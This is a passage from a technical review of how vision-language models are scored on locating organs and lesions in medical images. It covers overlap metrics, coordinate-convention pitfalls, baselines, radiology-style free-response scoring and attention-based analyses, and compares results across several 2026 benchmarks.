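A model that writes a report has to name its regions as well as draw them, but plain IoU ignores the names. Salcan and colleagues propose Grounding-IoU (G-IoU), which scores both. It pairs predicted regions with true ones by how similar their labels are, using the cosine similarity of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase). It then multiplies each pair's IoU by that similarity, adds up the results and divides by the number of predicted or true regions, whichever is larger. G-IoU is unrelated to the similarly named generalised IoU, which is used as a training loss.

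Suppose the reference has one region, "left lower lobe", and the model returns two, "lower lobe of left lung" and "aorta". If the lobe labels have a similarity of 0.95 and the boxes have an IoU of 0.80, the pair contributes 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Dividing by two gives a G-IoU of 0.38, so the extra aorta region halves the score.

G-IoU may penalize left-right errors too little. "Left lower lobe" and "right lower lobe" differ by one word and probably have similar embeddings, so a model that boxes the correct lobe but labels it with the wrong side could keep most of its score. Rayeed and colleagues had a similar problem with a graded score for bird anatomy, which compares the positions of body parts. "Left wing" scored 0.883 out of 1 when the answer was "right wing". Human annotators rejected such answers, and Rayeed and colleagues went back to exact matching for questions about sides.

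Salcan and colleagues also caution against using G-IoU to compare the two versions of RadGrounder. The box version scored 43.6% and the mask version 36.9%, but as the disc example above shows, an equally large error can lower a mask's score more than a box's.

The simplest measure is point accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the model's single predicted point falls inside the true region. A heatmap can be scored the same way by its strongest point, although studies of internal attention also measure how the weight spreads over the image. Point accuracy does not measure the region's extent, and large targets are again easier. On an image 1,000 pixels square, a random point lands in a 400-pixel organ box 16% of the time and in a 40-pixel lesion 0.16% of the time. Curved structures are also a problem because LocAnyMed's reference point is the structure's centroid, which can lie outside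 a C-shaped vessel. Fair scoring then requires accepting points within a set distance of the reference instead of points inside an outline.

### When a reply contains no usable box

In Bio-VQA, the program that reads the replies found a box in only 52.3% of those from LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. Those boxes had a mean IoU of 0.170, which fell to 0.089 when Rayeed and colleagues counted the other replies as 0. The 0.170 describes how well the model locates an animal when the program can find a box in its reply, and the 0.089 describes how useful the model would be to someone who needs a box every time.

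Chen and colleagues mix the two approaches. They state in their methods section that the empty boxes recorded for unreadable replies stay in the final score, but their main table averages only readable boxes. The choice hardly affects the leading commercial models, since 99–100% of their replies contained a box. But a model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on answers alone returned no readable box for any of 418 requests, so its mean IoU is 0 if unreadable replies are counted and undefined if they are left out.

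The program can also be at fault. An early version of Chen and colleagues' parser accepted coordinates only inside square brackets, so it discarded up to half of the boxes that GPT-5.1 drew in the self-grounding experiment. They fixed the parser before producing the results in the July 2026 version.

Even a readable reply may not be an attempt to locate anything. In Bio-VQA, nearly all replies from Molmo2-8B and Phi-3.5-Vision contained a well-formed box, but most of those boxes were copied from the example in the prompt.

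### The same four numbers, a different box

A readable, correct box can also score 0 if the program assumes the wrong coordinate convention (the order and scale of the numbers). Bio-VQA's prompt specified the top-left corner, width and height in pixels and prohibited normalised coordinates, but many models used them anyway. Rayeed and colleagues therefore scored each model's replies under eight conventions and kept the one that gave the highest result.

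InternVL3-38B's mean IoU was 0.147 when the program read its replies as requested, and 0.829 when it read them as two opposite corners on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Using the wrong convention would have lowered the model's score by 0.68 and made one of the better models look like one of the worst. (The paper's leaderboard gives the model 0.744, which would make the difference 0.60.) Keeping the best of eight readings can only raise a score, but chance can't explain a gap this large over thousands of images.

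The paper doesn't discuss another pattern in the leaderboard. The six highest-scoring models all ignored the requested format, while that format was the best fit for the other twelve models' replies. Perhaps the six had learned to locate objects in other formats and kept using them despite the instruction. The twelve may be worse at locating things, or the unfamiliar format may have lowered some of their scores. The experiment used only one prompt, so it can't separate these explanations.

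Coordinate conventions differ between developers and between versions of the same model. According to Google's documentation, Gemini puts the vertical coordinate first, as RadGrounder does, and uses a scale of 0 to 1,000. Qwen2.5-VL writes pixel coordinates, but its successor, Qwen3-VL, uses the 0-to-1,000 scale. That scale also fitted Qwen3-VL's replies best in Bio-VQA.

This could affect Chen and colleagues' results, because they used one prompt and one parser for every model and report no check of conventions. A valid box can still use the wrong convention, so the fact that nearly every reply contained a valid box is not enough to support their conclusion that format is not to blame for low scores. Suppose a model correctly locates the nodule in the opening case and writes [300, 640, 350, 690], with the vertical coordinate first. A program that reads the horizontal coordinate first will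 draw the box in the other lung. A wrong scale also misplaces the box. On a CT slice 512 pixels wide, a left edge of 640 on the 1,000-point scale should be at pixel 328, but a program that treats 640 as a pixel position will put it outside the image.

Another of Chen and colleagues' measures can partly check whether a model gave its coordinates in the order the prompt specified. They took 56 requests per model that named a side, such as "Left Kidney", and counted a side-swap whenever the centre of the predicted box fell in the opposite half of the image from the centre of the true one. Because paired organs lie at similar heights, coordinates in the wrong order would put the left and right organs on the same side of the image, and roughly half of the requests would count as side-swaps. Gemini-2.5-Pro had 3 out of 56, so it probably followed the order in the prompt. Gemini-3-Flash had 18,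 which could reflect real confusion about sides or a different convention in some of its replies. Scoring the saved replies under several conventions, as Rayeed and colleagues did, would show which explanation is right.

### What a constant box scores

Even when read correctly, an IoU is hard to interpret without knowing what a program could score by ignoring the image. Chen and colleagues use a centre-box baseline, which draws the same central box every time. On their SLAKE requests, this baseline has a mean IoU of 0.10 and an Acc@0.5 of 2.6%.

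Rayeed and colleagues' version predicts the average of the true boxes for every photograph. This constant box has a mean IoU of 0.415 and beats 12 of the 18 models, partly because Bio-VQA's localisation task uses photographs with a single animal in the foreground, so the true boxes tend to be large and central. Unlike a plain centre box, it is also positioned using the true boxes. The result provides little evidence about medical images, but it shows that on some tests a model can score 0.4 and still do worse than a program that doesn't use the image.

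To allow for this, Rayeed and colleagues calculate lift, which is (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). Lift is 0 for a model that only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect model. A mean IoU of 0.50 would give a lift of 0.15 on their photographs and 0.44 on Chen and colleagues' SLAKE requests.

A single centre box is a weak baseline for medical images because anatomy is so predictable. The heart is in nearly the same place on most frontal chest X-rays. A program could learn the average box for each organ and return it without using the image at all. Rayeed and colleagues apply this idea to another task, measuring the wing cases of beetles. A program that gives the same length and width for every beetle comes within 20% of the truth 41% of the time, and 15 of the 18 models do worse. An organ-by-organ baseline would show how much of a model's score on organs comes from using the patient's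 image. The baseline would be much weaker on lesions, which can appear almost anywhere in an organ.

### Is 0.5 a sensible threshold for medicine?

The 0.5 threshold comes from tests on everyday photographs, and whether it suits medicine depends on what the box is for. If an X-ray 1,000 pixels wide covers 40 cm of the patient, the 40-pixel lesion in the table is 16 mm across. The 200-pixel box around it fails with an IoU of 0.04, but it covers only 4% of the image. A radiologist who looked inside the box would probably see the lesion.

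A threshold of 0.5 is too lenient for measurement. A square box centred on the same lesion passes at any width from 28 to 57 pixels, or 11 to 23 mm. Doctors use the size of a lung nodule to decide on follow-up, and a box that could be wrong by this much would be a poor guide.

Radiology has its own way of scoring locations, which is closer to the first use. In a free-response study, a reader marks every suspicious spot and gives each mark a confidence rating. A mark is a hit if it meets a preset criterion, such as falling within a certain distance of a lesion's centre, and a false positive otherwise. Researchers then plot the share of lesions found against the average number of false positives per image as the required confidence falls, which gives a free-response ROC curve. Suppose 100 scans contain 50 nodules. If the marks with at least 90% confidence include 30 hits and 10 false positives,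 the reader finds 60% of nodules with 0.1 false positives per scan. Accepting marks down to 50% confidence might raise this to 80% of nodules, with one false positive per scan.

An ordinary ROC curve uses only the reader's confidence that the image as a whole is abnormal, so it would give full credit to the "yes" in the opening case even though the box is in the wrong lung. The free-response method would count that box as a false positive and the nodule as missed.

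LUNA16, a lung-nodule challenge whose CT scans are part of LocAnyMed's training data, counts a mark as a hit if it lies within one nodule radius of the nodule's centre. The final score averages the share of nodules found at seven rates of false positives, from one in eight scans to eight per scan. Applying this criterion to the centres of the boxes in the table would change two verdicts. The box that is 10 pixels off both horizontally and vertically would become a hit, because its centre is 14 pixels from the lesion's centre and the radius is 20 pixels. The 200-pixel box would also become a hit if the lesion is near its middle.

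Most VLMs can't produce such a curve as they stand, because they list boxes without confidence scores, so one set of replies gives only a single point on the graph. VividMed's decoder does give a probability for each box, and researchers could derive a rough confidence for other models' boxes from the probabilities of the coordinate tokens. Even without a curve, a radiologist would learn more from the share of lesions hit and the number of false positives per image than from a mean IoU.

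### How closely do experts agree?

An IoU of 1 means the predicted box exactly matches one reference box, but another expert might have drawn a different one. Suppose one radiologist draws a 100 × 100 pixel box around only the dense core of a hazy opacity, and another draws a 150 × 150 pixel box that also takes in the faint margin. The IoU between them is 10,000/22,500 = 0.44, so a model that reproduced the first radiologist's box exactly would fail Acc@0.5 against the second's. Radiologists would disagree less about a sharply outlined organ such as a kidney, which is one more reason to score organs and lesions separately.

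Some data sets make it possible to measure how closely radiologists agree on a finding's location. In VinDr-CXR, one of the sources of RadSight's chest X-ray boxes, three radiologists independently annotated each training image, so one finding can have up to three boxes. CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays for testing heatmaps, has outlines of the same findings from two groups of radiologists. Scoring the second group's outlines against the first group's, which serve as the reference, gives a human score to compare with the models' scores. Chen and colleagues compare their models with a centre box but not with a second reader, so their results show how far the models are from a perfect match, not from a radiologist's performance.

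For many organs, including all of RadGrounder's and RadSight's on CT, the reference location comes from the program TotalSegmentator rather than a human annotator. A high score then means that the model's prediction matches TotalSegmentator's output. If TotalSegmentator has cut off part of a liver, a model that correctly boxes the whole organ scores lower.

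## How well do current models find organs and disease?

Without extra training, the better VLMs of 2026 can draw a box around a large organ in roughly the right place, but they miss most small lesions. On the broadest benchmark, which mixes medical and biological images, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra scored highest, drawing a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 for 29.6% of requests.

"Extra training" means fine-tuning on bounding boxes on medical images, like those in the test. A model without it may still have learned to draw boxes around everyday objects, and its developers may have trained it on medical images and reports.

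### Finding organs in SLAKE

Chen and colleagues used SLAKE's annotations to generate 418 location requests for 168 images. Most of the targets are organs, and some are abnormalities such as lung cancer.

| System | Type | Mean IoU | Acc@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | general VLM | 0.24 | 17.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general VLM | 0.20 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | general VLM | 0.16 | 6.9% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | general VLM | 0.13 | 4.3% |
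| Gemini-2.5-Pro | general VLM | 0.11 | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general VLM | 0.11 | 4.1% |
| Lingshu-7B | medical VLM | 0.07 | 2.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | medical VLM | 0.05 | 0.0% |
| Grounding DINO | detector | 0.08 | 0.7% |
| Same central box every time | baseline | 0.10 | 2.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no untrained system "meaningfully clears" the centre-box baseline. That is right for most of the systems in the table but too harsh on the top two. GPT-5.5 has more than twice the baseline's mean IoU. Its Acc@0.5 of 17.9% is about seven times the baseline's, and with 418 requests the sampling error is only about two percentage points. GPT-5.5 is clearly using the image, but it is far from useful for marking organs, since more than four in five of its boxes fall short of an IoU of 0.5.

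Gemini-3-Flash has a lower mean IoU than GPT-5.5 but a slightly higher Acc@0.5, so it produces about as many good boxes, but its other boxes are worse on average. The two models may really fail in different ways, or Gemini may have given some boxes in its native coordinate convention, a possibility Chen and colleagues did not test.

Chen and colleagues' single prompt probably favoured OpenAI's models. *BOP-Refer* (2026), a benchmark for locating objects in non-medical images, uses a separate prompt for each family of models. Its prompt for GPT-5.5 and several later GPT models asks for pixel coordinates with the horizontal one first, as Chen and colleagues' prompt did. Gemini's native format uses a different order and scale. The prompt's format is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's score of 0.24, but it could have lowered the two Gemini scores.

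### Large and small targets

Chen and colleagues' scores for each quarter of the targets, by area, show that most models do much better on large ones.

| Mean IoU | Smallest quarter | Second | Third | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.056 | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.438 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.102 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.033 | 0.123 | 0.178 | 0.310 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 0.026 | 0.111 | 0.141 | 0.228 |
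| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.016 | 0.106 | 0.119 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.115 | 0.261 |

GPT-5.5's score on the smallest targets is about an eighth of its score on the largest. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the model boxing the surrounding organ or a whole quadrant of the image when asked for a lesion. They illustrate two cases. All five models' boxes overlap an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, with IoUs from 0.34 to 0.74, but four of the five models completely miss the small lung cancer.

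Some of the drop is due to geometry. Suppose a model's boxes are the right size but always 78 pixels off to one side. On an organ 200 pixels wide, the IoU is 122/278 = 0.44, which is about what GPT-5.5 scores on the largest quarter. On a lesion 50 pixels wide, the same error leaves no overlap. A model could therefore be equally precise on both kinds of target and still produce a table like this one.

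If the model finds the lesion but places the box imprecisely, finer images or better training on coordinates should help. They won't help much if the model boxes the whole organ because it never found the lesion. The distance in pixels between the centres of the true and predicted boxes would help distinguish these two explanations, but Chen and colleagues report only overlap for each quarter.

Gemini-3-Flash doesn't fit either explanation. It has the best score of the six models on the smallest targets and the worst on the largest, which would be an odd pattern of ability. Chance is an unlikely cause, with about 104 requests in each size quarter. The first thing to check would be mixed coordinate conventions.

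### Left and right

On the 56 requests that named a side, GPT-5.5 put its box in the correct half of the image every time. Gemini-2.5-Pro put it in the wrong half 5% of the time, Qwen-VL-Max 14%, Gemini-3-Flash 32%, GLM-4V-Plus 73% and GPT-5.1 75%.

A model that guessed the side or swapped its coordinates would be wrong about half the time, so neither explains a 75% error rate. GPT-5.1 and GLM-4V-Plus seem to distinguish left from right fairly consistently but reverse them, boxing the patient's left kidney on the left of the image. Telling the model that the patient's left appears on the right of the image might correct many of these errors, though Chen and colleagues did not try it.

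Correcting GPT-5.1's swapped boxes would be worthwhile for safety but would improve its average only modestly. The 42 swapped boxes are 10% of the 418 requests, so even if each became a perfect match, mean IoU would rise by only 0.10, from 0.16 to 0.26. GPT-5.5 makes no such errors and still averages 0.24.

### One model, four scores

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored between 0.1% and 36% in four other evaluations. Wang and colleagues compared it with LocAnyMed. Liu and colleagues compared it with RadSight on Perception-Bench, which has 1.13 million items, 196,484 of which require a location. *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Fecso, Morano and colleagues, 2026) tested it on cross-sectional scans of the retina's layers. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) drew on 410 data sets from medicine and biology, 76 of them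 made for object detection.

| Evaluation | What the model has to box | Source of the boxes | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | organs, lesions, fractures, dental findings and polyps | masks and boxes in public data sets | F1 of 36.0% at IoU 0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | disease on chest X-rays | radiologists' annotations in four public data sets | mean IoU of 17.1% |
| Fecso and colleagues | 13 signs of eye disease | retinal specialists | F1 of 13.3% |
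| D'Cunha and colleagues | a named target in anything from a microscope slide to an X-ray | human annotators of public data sets | F1 of 0.1% at IoU 0.5 |

The 0.1% score almost certainly reflects the output format. MMBU's reference answers give the top-left corner, width and height in pixels, which is not Qwen3-VL's usual convention. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B scores 0.3% on the same task, while its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which writes pixel coordinates, scores 4.7%. The newer model beats the older one on all six of MMBU's classification scores, so weaker image recognition is unlikely to explain its lower score here.

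MMBU also has a multiple-choice version of the task, in which the model has to pick the right box from a list. Random picks would score 17.2%, but Qwen3-VL-8B scores 0.6%. Misreading images could hardly produce a score so far below chance. D'Cunha and colleagues count a reply as wrong if their program finds no valid option in it, and this probably happened with most of Qwen3-VL-8B's replies.

### How much the type of image matters

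Wang and colleagues' evaluation has two test sets. The first has 45,437 requests on held-out images from the same data sets that LocAnyMed trained on, and the second has 48,237 requests on images from other data sets. The requests follow 50 templates, such as "Locate all instances of" followed by the target, with synonyms and sides added. About a quarter of the requests name something that isn't in the image.

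On the first set, GPT-5.5 averages an F1 of 30.24% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with results that vary widely. At a threshold of 0.95, its F1 falls to 0.24%, which is unsurprising given how little error that threshold allows.

| F1 at IoU 0.5 | CT | Ultrasound | X-ray | Optical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first set | 7.7% | 41.4% | 38.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, second set | 15.5% | 56.6% | 12.1% | 37.0% |
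| Qwen3-VL-8B, first set | 32.7% | 33.3% | 43.5% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, second set | 24.5% | 30.8% | 19.3% | 63.8% |

Both models do well on the optical images, where the target is a polyp in a colour picture from inside the bowel. Of the four image types, these are most like the everyday photographs that general models learn from. They make up only 1% of the requests, compared with 44% for ultrasound, so they hardly affect the overall score.

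GPT-5.5's scores of 7.7% on CT and 17.9% on SLAKE, which also has many CT slices, are not directly comparable because the metrics and targets differ. Wang and colleagues draw a separate box around each disconnected piece of a structure, so one box around the whole structure may match none of them.

X-ray tasks vary in difficulty. GPT-5.5 scores 38.4% on the first set, which has fractures and dental findings, but only 12.1% on the second, which has chest X-rays and a different collection of dental images. LocAnyMed's drop might come from losing familiar training data, but GPT-5.5's can't, because it wasn't fine-tuned on either set. The second set's targets, or the way annotators boxed them, must be harder to match.

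Qwen3-VL-8B appears to beat GPT-5.5 on the first set, with 36.03% at a threshold of 0.5. But it also scores 18.60% at 0.95, which is hard to believe for an untrained model. Qwen3-VL-32B's CT results are even stranger. It scores 26.7% at 0.5 and averages 23.4% over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so raising the threshold hardly lowers its score.

A correct "none" behaves like that, because it is equally correct at every threshold, but real boxes around small structures don't. If Wang and colleagues' program counts a correct "none" as a hit, much of Qwen3-VL's lead could come from declining to draw a box. They write that only an explicit "none" is correct when the target is absent, but not whether such replies count towards F1. However, LocAnyMed answers 93% of the absent-target requests in the first set correctly, but its F1 at 0.95 on the second set is only 1.6%. If correct "none" replies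 counted, it would have to get nearly all the absent targets in the second set wrong to score that low. Both this explanation and Qwen3-VL's lead are therefore uncertain.

### Chest disease and organs in 3D

On Perception-Bench's chest X-rays, Liu and colleagues tested only open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Mean IoU ranged from 5.5% for OmniCT-7B to 22.4% for Lingshu-7B, with the general model InternVL-3.5-8B just behind at 21.9%.

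Lingshu-7B comes first here, but it scored 0.07 on SLAKE, below the centre box. Part of the difference comes from Liu and colleagues' averaging rule, which leaves out missed targets when an image has several. The targets also differ, because an enlarged heart or a large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) fills much of a chest X-ray, so even a rough box overlaps it. Neither score measures how well Lingshu-7B finds organs and disease in general.

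Perception-Bench takes its organ boxes for CT volumes from TotalSegmentator and its lesion boxes from an annotated collection of abdominal scans. Most VLMs can't write the six coordinates of a 3D box, so Liu and colleagues report 3D scores for only two existing models. M3D-Phi-3-4B has a mean IoU of 27.4% and 3D-Rad-Phi-3-4B has 5.2%.

The CT targets must be mostly organs, which would explain why M3D scores higher on them than any untrained model does on flat X-rays, even though errors in depth also reduce a 3D score. RadSight, which did train on such boxes, averages 64.7% over all the 3D targets but only 8.3% on pancreatic lesions, 7.6% on kidney lesions and 2.6% on liver lesions. An average that high is possible only if lesions are a small share of the test, so it is almost no guide to how well a model finds liver tumours.

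### When every target is a sign of disease

Fecso and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include organs, which would raise the average. Retinal specialists drew boxes around every instance of 13 findings in 815 scans, for a total of 4,537 boxes, or about 5.6 per scan. The findings range from a macular hole, a distinct gap in the centre of the retina, to scattered bright dots and gradual loss of a cell layer.

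InternVL3.5-30B-A3B had the highest F1, 23.7%, of the 27 open models without extra training. Its precision was 47.9% and its recall 16.5%, so about half of its boxes marked a real finding, but it found only about one finding in six. All the models had higher precision than recall, which Fecso and colleagues consider more dangerous than the reverse. A doctor can check a false box and dismiss it, but the output doesn't show where the model missed a finding.

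The scoring was fairly generous. VLMs often scatter several small boxes over one lesion, which one-to-one matching penalises. Fecso and colleagues instead merge all the predicted boxes that sufficiently overlap a true box and compare the combined shape with the true box, so the use of several boxes for one lesion does not explain the low recall.

The best model's F1 score was 70.6% for macular holes and 10.2% for loss of the retinal pigment epithelium, the cell layer beneath the retina's light-sensing cells. Larger models did not consistently score higher. Among the Qwen3-VL models, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 16.9% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 13.3%.

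Fecso and colleagues also asked the models whether each finding was present. The best balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on scans with the finding and scans without it, was 73%. Comparing this with the F1 of 23.7% for locating findings exaggerates the gap between answering and locating, because guessing "yes" or "no" already gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, while random boxes would score close to zero. A score of 73% is a little under halfway from guessing to perfect, so these models were often wrong about whether the disease was there as well as where it was.

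Results are similarly poor on abdominal CT, even for models built specifically for grounding. *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 500 expert-verified cases, with findings from cancer patients and emergency departments. Existing grounding models had hit rates below 0.25 on it.

Experts also disagree with each other about locations, which puts these low scores in context. *XFlow* (2026) gives a human benchmark of only 0.314 for average mask overlap on the chest X-rays in CheXlocalize. By that standard, Lingshu-7B's 22.4% on Perception-Bench is less poor than it sounds. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different images, one scores masks and the other boxes, and Liu and colleagues' average leaves out some misses.

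Disagreement between experts can't excuse a box in the wrong lung, or GPT-5.5's low score on SLAKE's organs, which have clearer outlines.

### Medical models are not better at this

Some medical models are worse at finding things in medical images than the general models they started from. This comparison is the cleanest way to check whether medical training helps. In Chen and colleagues' test, Lingshu-7B has a mean IoU of 0.07, compared with 0.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its starting point. In D'Cunha and colleagues' main comparison, Lingshu-32B boxes 0.4% of targets correctly, compared with 4.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. MedGemma-4B and OctoMed-7B also score slightly below their starting points, but within the margin of error.

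Medical training may have weakened an ability that the general model already had. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers alone, and it stopped writing boxes altogether. A medical model trained mostly on questions, answers and reports gets little practice at writing coordinates. It may also have become worse at following unfamiliar formats, in which case some of the drop again reflects trouble producing the requested output rather than trouble finding the target.

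*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but it compares medical models fine-tuned for the task with general models that were not. On 500 samples from MeCoVQA, an existing medical data set, two fine-tuned versions of MedGemma had an Acc@0.5 of 65% and 69%, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash had between 0% and 10%. This is evidence that fine-tuning works, but it can't show that medical models are better at localisation, because there is no score for MedGemma without the fine-tuning. Both general models are also old by now.

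Medical models also trail general ones on tasks other than localisation. *Sage-Med* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares 77 existing models and finds that the medical ones do worse on 29 of 31 public benchmarks that include images. Its own medical model, which was trained partly on bounding boxes, performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-6.2-Sol on visual grounding, so medical training doesn't have to make a model worse at this if it includes practice at locating things.

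### The newest models

Most of these results are for models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models in July 2026, and the open models on Perception-Bench are older. The best evidence on the GPT-6 series and Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models comes from a second evaluation by D'Cunha and colleagues, which covers about 25,000 items across all tasks. In each prompt, they gave the model the image type, specimen and body part, and asked it to reason before answering.

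| Model | Picks the right box from a list | Draws a box with IoU of at least 0.5 | Names what is in a given box |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 59.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 59.1% | 22.9% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.7% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.3% | 18.6% | 26.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 46.8% | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8% | 14.0% | 26.9% |
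| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.3% | 1.3% | 14.1% |

Localisation is improving quickly. Claude Opus 5 drew 14.0% of boxes correctly and Opus 5.5 drew 24.3%, while GPT-5.6-Sol drew 18.6% correctly and GPT-6-Sol drew 22.9%. The newest models would therefore probably score higher on SLAKE than the models Chen and colleagues tested.

The leading models pick the right box from a list at least twice as often as they draw an acceptable one. They may locate the target roughly but fail to give precise coordinates. Or the wrong boxes may be so far from the target that a rough estimate of its position is enough to rule them out. Either way, if a model picks the right box 60% of the time and draws an acceptable one 30% of the time, the 30% understates how much spatial information it has. Rough information may be enough for a radiologist who only needs to know where to look.

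Models also have trouble recognising structures. When the image comes with a box already drawn and the model has to name what is inside, GPT-6-Astra is right 28.4% of the time. This is close to its success rate at drawing boxes, though the two columns aren't strictly comparable, since naming requires an exact match and drawing requires an overlap of 0.5. A model that can't recognise a structure inside a box will also have trouble finding it in the whole image. Some of the apparent failures of visual grounding are therefore probably failures of semantic grounding, in which the model hasn't learned what the target looks like.

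Coordinate conventions may still be causing errors. Qwen3.8-27B draws only 1.3% of boxes correctly but picks the right one 24.3% of the time, and *BOP-Refer* lists a scale of 0 to 1,000 as the standard for Qwen models. Claude models write pixel coordinates. With Claude Opus 4.6, the software that passes images to the model shrinks large ones first, so the coordinates refer to the smaller copy. *BOP-Refer* converts them back to the original size. An evaluation that skips this step will misplace correct boxes on large images, which are common in medicine.

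MMBU's scores also cover far more than radiology, including electron microscopy, stained tissue and some non-human specimens. GPT-6-Astra's 29.6% is an average over all of MMBU's detection tasks, so its score on chest X-rays or CT alone could be much higher or lower. None of these evaluations gives a score for Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 series, so the best current model may already do better.

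## Do the answers depend on the region that matters?

A model that draws its box in the wrong place may still have used the right part of the image to answer. To check which part it used, researchers can measure the attention inside the model, or change the image and see whether the answer changes. Measuring attention is easier, but changing the image gives much stronger evidence of what an answer depends on.

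### Attention on medical images

In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu and colleagues use VGMED, their set of about 28,000 questions on boxed organs and lesions, to measure where attention falls in medical models. Its 13,962 images come from 44 public data sets, and each has one question about whether the boxed structure is present and one about how it looks. GPT-4 wrote the questions about appearance. Doctors from general practice, neurology and radiology then rated each question from 1 to 5 on its clinical relevance, how directly it referred to the boxed region and how little medical knowledge it required. They discarded any question that scored below 3 on any of these.

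For comparison, Liu and colleagues generated the same kinds of questions about an equal number of everyday photographs from COCO, a large collection with boxes drawn around objects.

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights. For each layer, Liu and colleagues average the heads' weights from the last input token to each image patch, which gives a map of the image. They adjust this map using the map for the prompt "Write a general description of the image", so that patches that receive weight regardless of the question count for less.

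Their simplest measure is the attention ratio, the share of attention inside the true box divided by the share of the image that the box covers. Suppose an image has 576 patches and the box covers 36 of them, or 6.25%. If those patches receive 12.5% of the attention, the ratio is 12.5/6.25 = 2.0. Attention spread evenly over the image would give a ratio of 1, and attention entirely inside this box would give 16.

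The ratio doesn't measure how attention is distributed within the box, which matters if a question requires the whole structure. Liu and colleagues therefore also compare the attention map with an ideal map that spreads all the attention evenly over the box. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the maps is the average of ln(ideal weight / actual weight) over the patches in the box. It is 0 for a perfect match. In the example, the ideal weight of each patch is 1/36. If the 12.5% is spread evenly over the box, each patch has an eighth of its ideal weight, so the KL divergence is ln 8, or 2.08. If half of the box receives 12% and the other half only 0.5%, the attention ratio is still 2.0, but the KL divergence rises to 3.02.

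KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few patches with almost no attention can dominate it. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each of the two maps with their average, which keeps the result between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69). Evenly spread attention, with 12.5% inside the box, scores 0.50. None of these measures accounts for where attention falls outside the box, so attention just beyond the edge of a nodule counts the same as attention in the other lung.

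All eight medical models that Liu and colleagues tested had lower attention ratios and higher divergences on medical images than on photographs. This held in most layers and for both kinds of question. The models did much better on photographs, so they had not simply lost the ability to match words to regions. The same gap appeared in LLaVA-v1.5, a general model, and in a version of one medical model whose vision encoder was trained on 15 million biomedical images and captions.

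Box size may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues drew the photographs at random and did not match the boxes for size. When attention is spread evenly, the KL divergence is 1.39 for a box that covers a quarter of the image and 4.61 for one that covers a hundredth. If the medical targets were smaller, their divergences would therefore be higher even with equally good attention. But size alone would not lower the attention ratio, because evenly spread attention gives a ratio of 1 for a box of any size.

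### What attention can show

Liu and colleagues conclude that even the best medical models "frequently rely on spurious or irrelevant regions". Attention alone can't establish this, because an attention weight determines how much a token takes from an image patch in one layer, which may have little or no effect on the answer.

Information about a nodule can also reach the answer without the nodule's patches receiving much weight. The vision encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so the numbers for a neighbouring patch may contain some information about the nodule. The information may also reach the last token through an earlier word in the question. Liu and colleagues tested this second possibility in two models by calculating maps from all the input tokens and from the question alone. Neither matched the true region better than the map from the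 last token did, so their choice of token is unlikely to explain the low scores.

When Xiong and colleagues knew which region an answer depended on, even the best purely attention-based maps overlapped it poorly. A model can therefore use the right region to answer when its attention map aligns weakly with that region.

The VGMED results show that attention in medical models responds to the named organ or lesion less precisely than it responds to the named object in a photograph. To test whether this causes wrong answers, Liu and colleagues blocked some of the attention with a method called VGRefine and measured accuracy. They did not run, on all of VGMED, tests that change the image, because the model has to process the image again after every change, which takes a lot of computation for 28,000 questions.

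### Early signs that correct answers could mislead

Researchers had reasons to doubt correct answers before they made these measurements. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model, on clinical image challenges. More than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers came with a flawed rationale, and the flaw was most often in its understanding of the image. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model's written explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

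*Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models with pairs of questions about the same image. In one example from its benchmark, ProbMed, an X-ray shows thickening of the lining around the lungs in the upper and middle lung fields. The model has to answer "yes" when asked about those fields and "no" when asked about the lower ones. GPT-4o answered 76.3% of single questions correctly, but got both questions right in only 55.6% of pairs. Most of that drop comes from the stricter scoring, since a model that is right 76.3% of the time and makes its errors independently would get 58% of pairs right.

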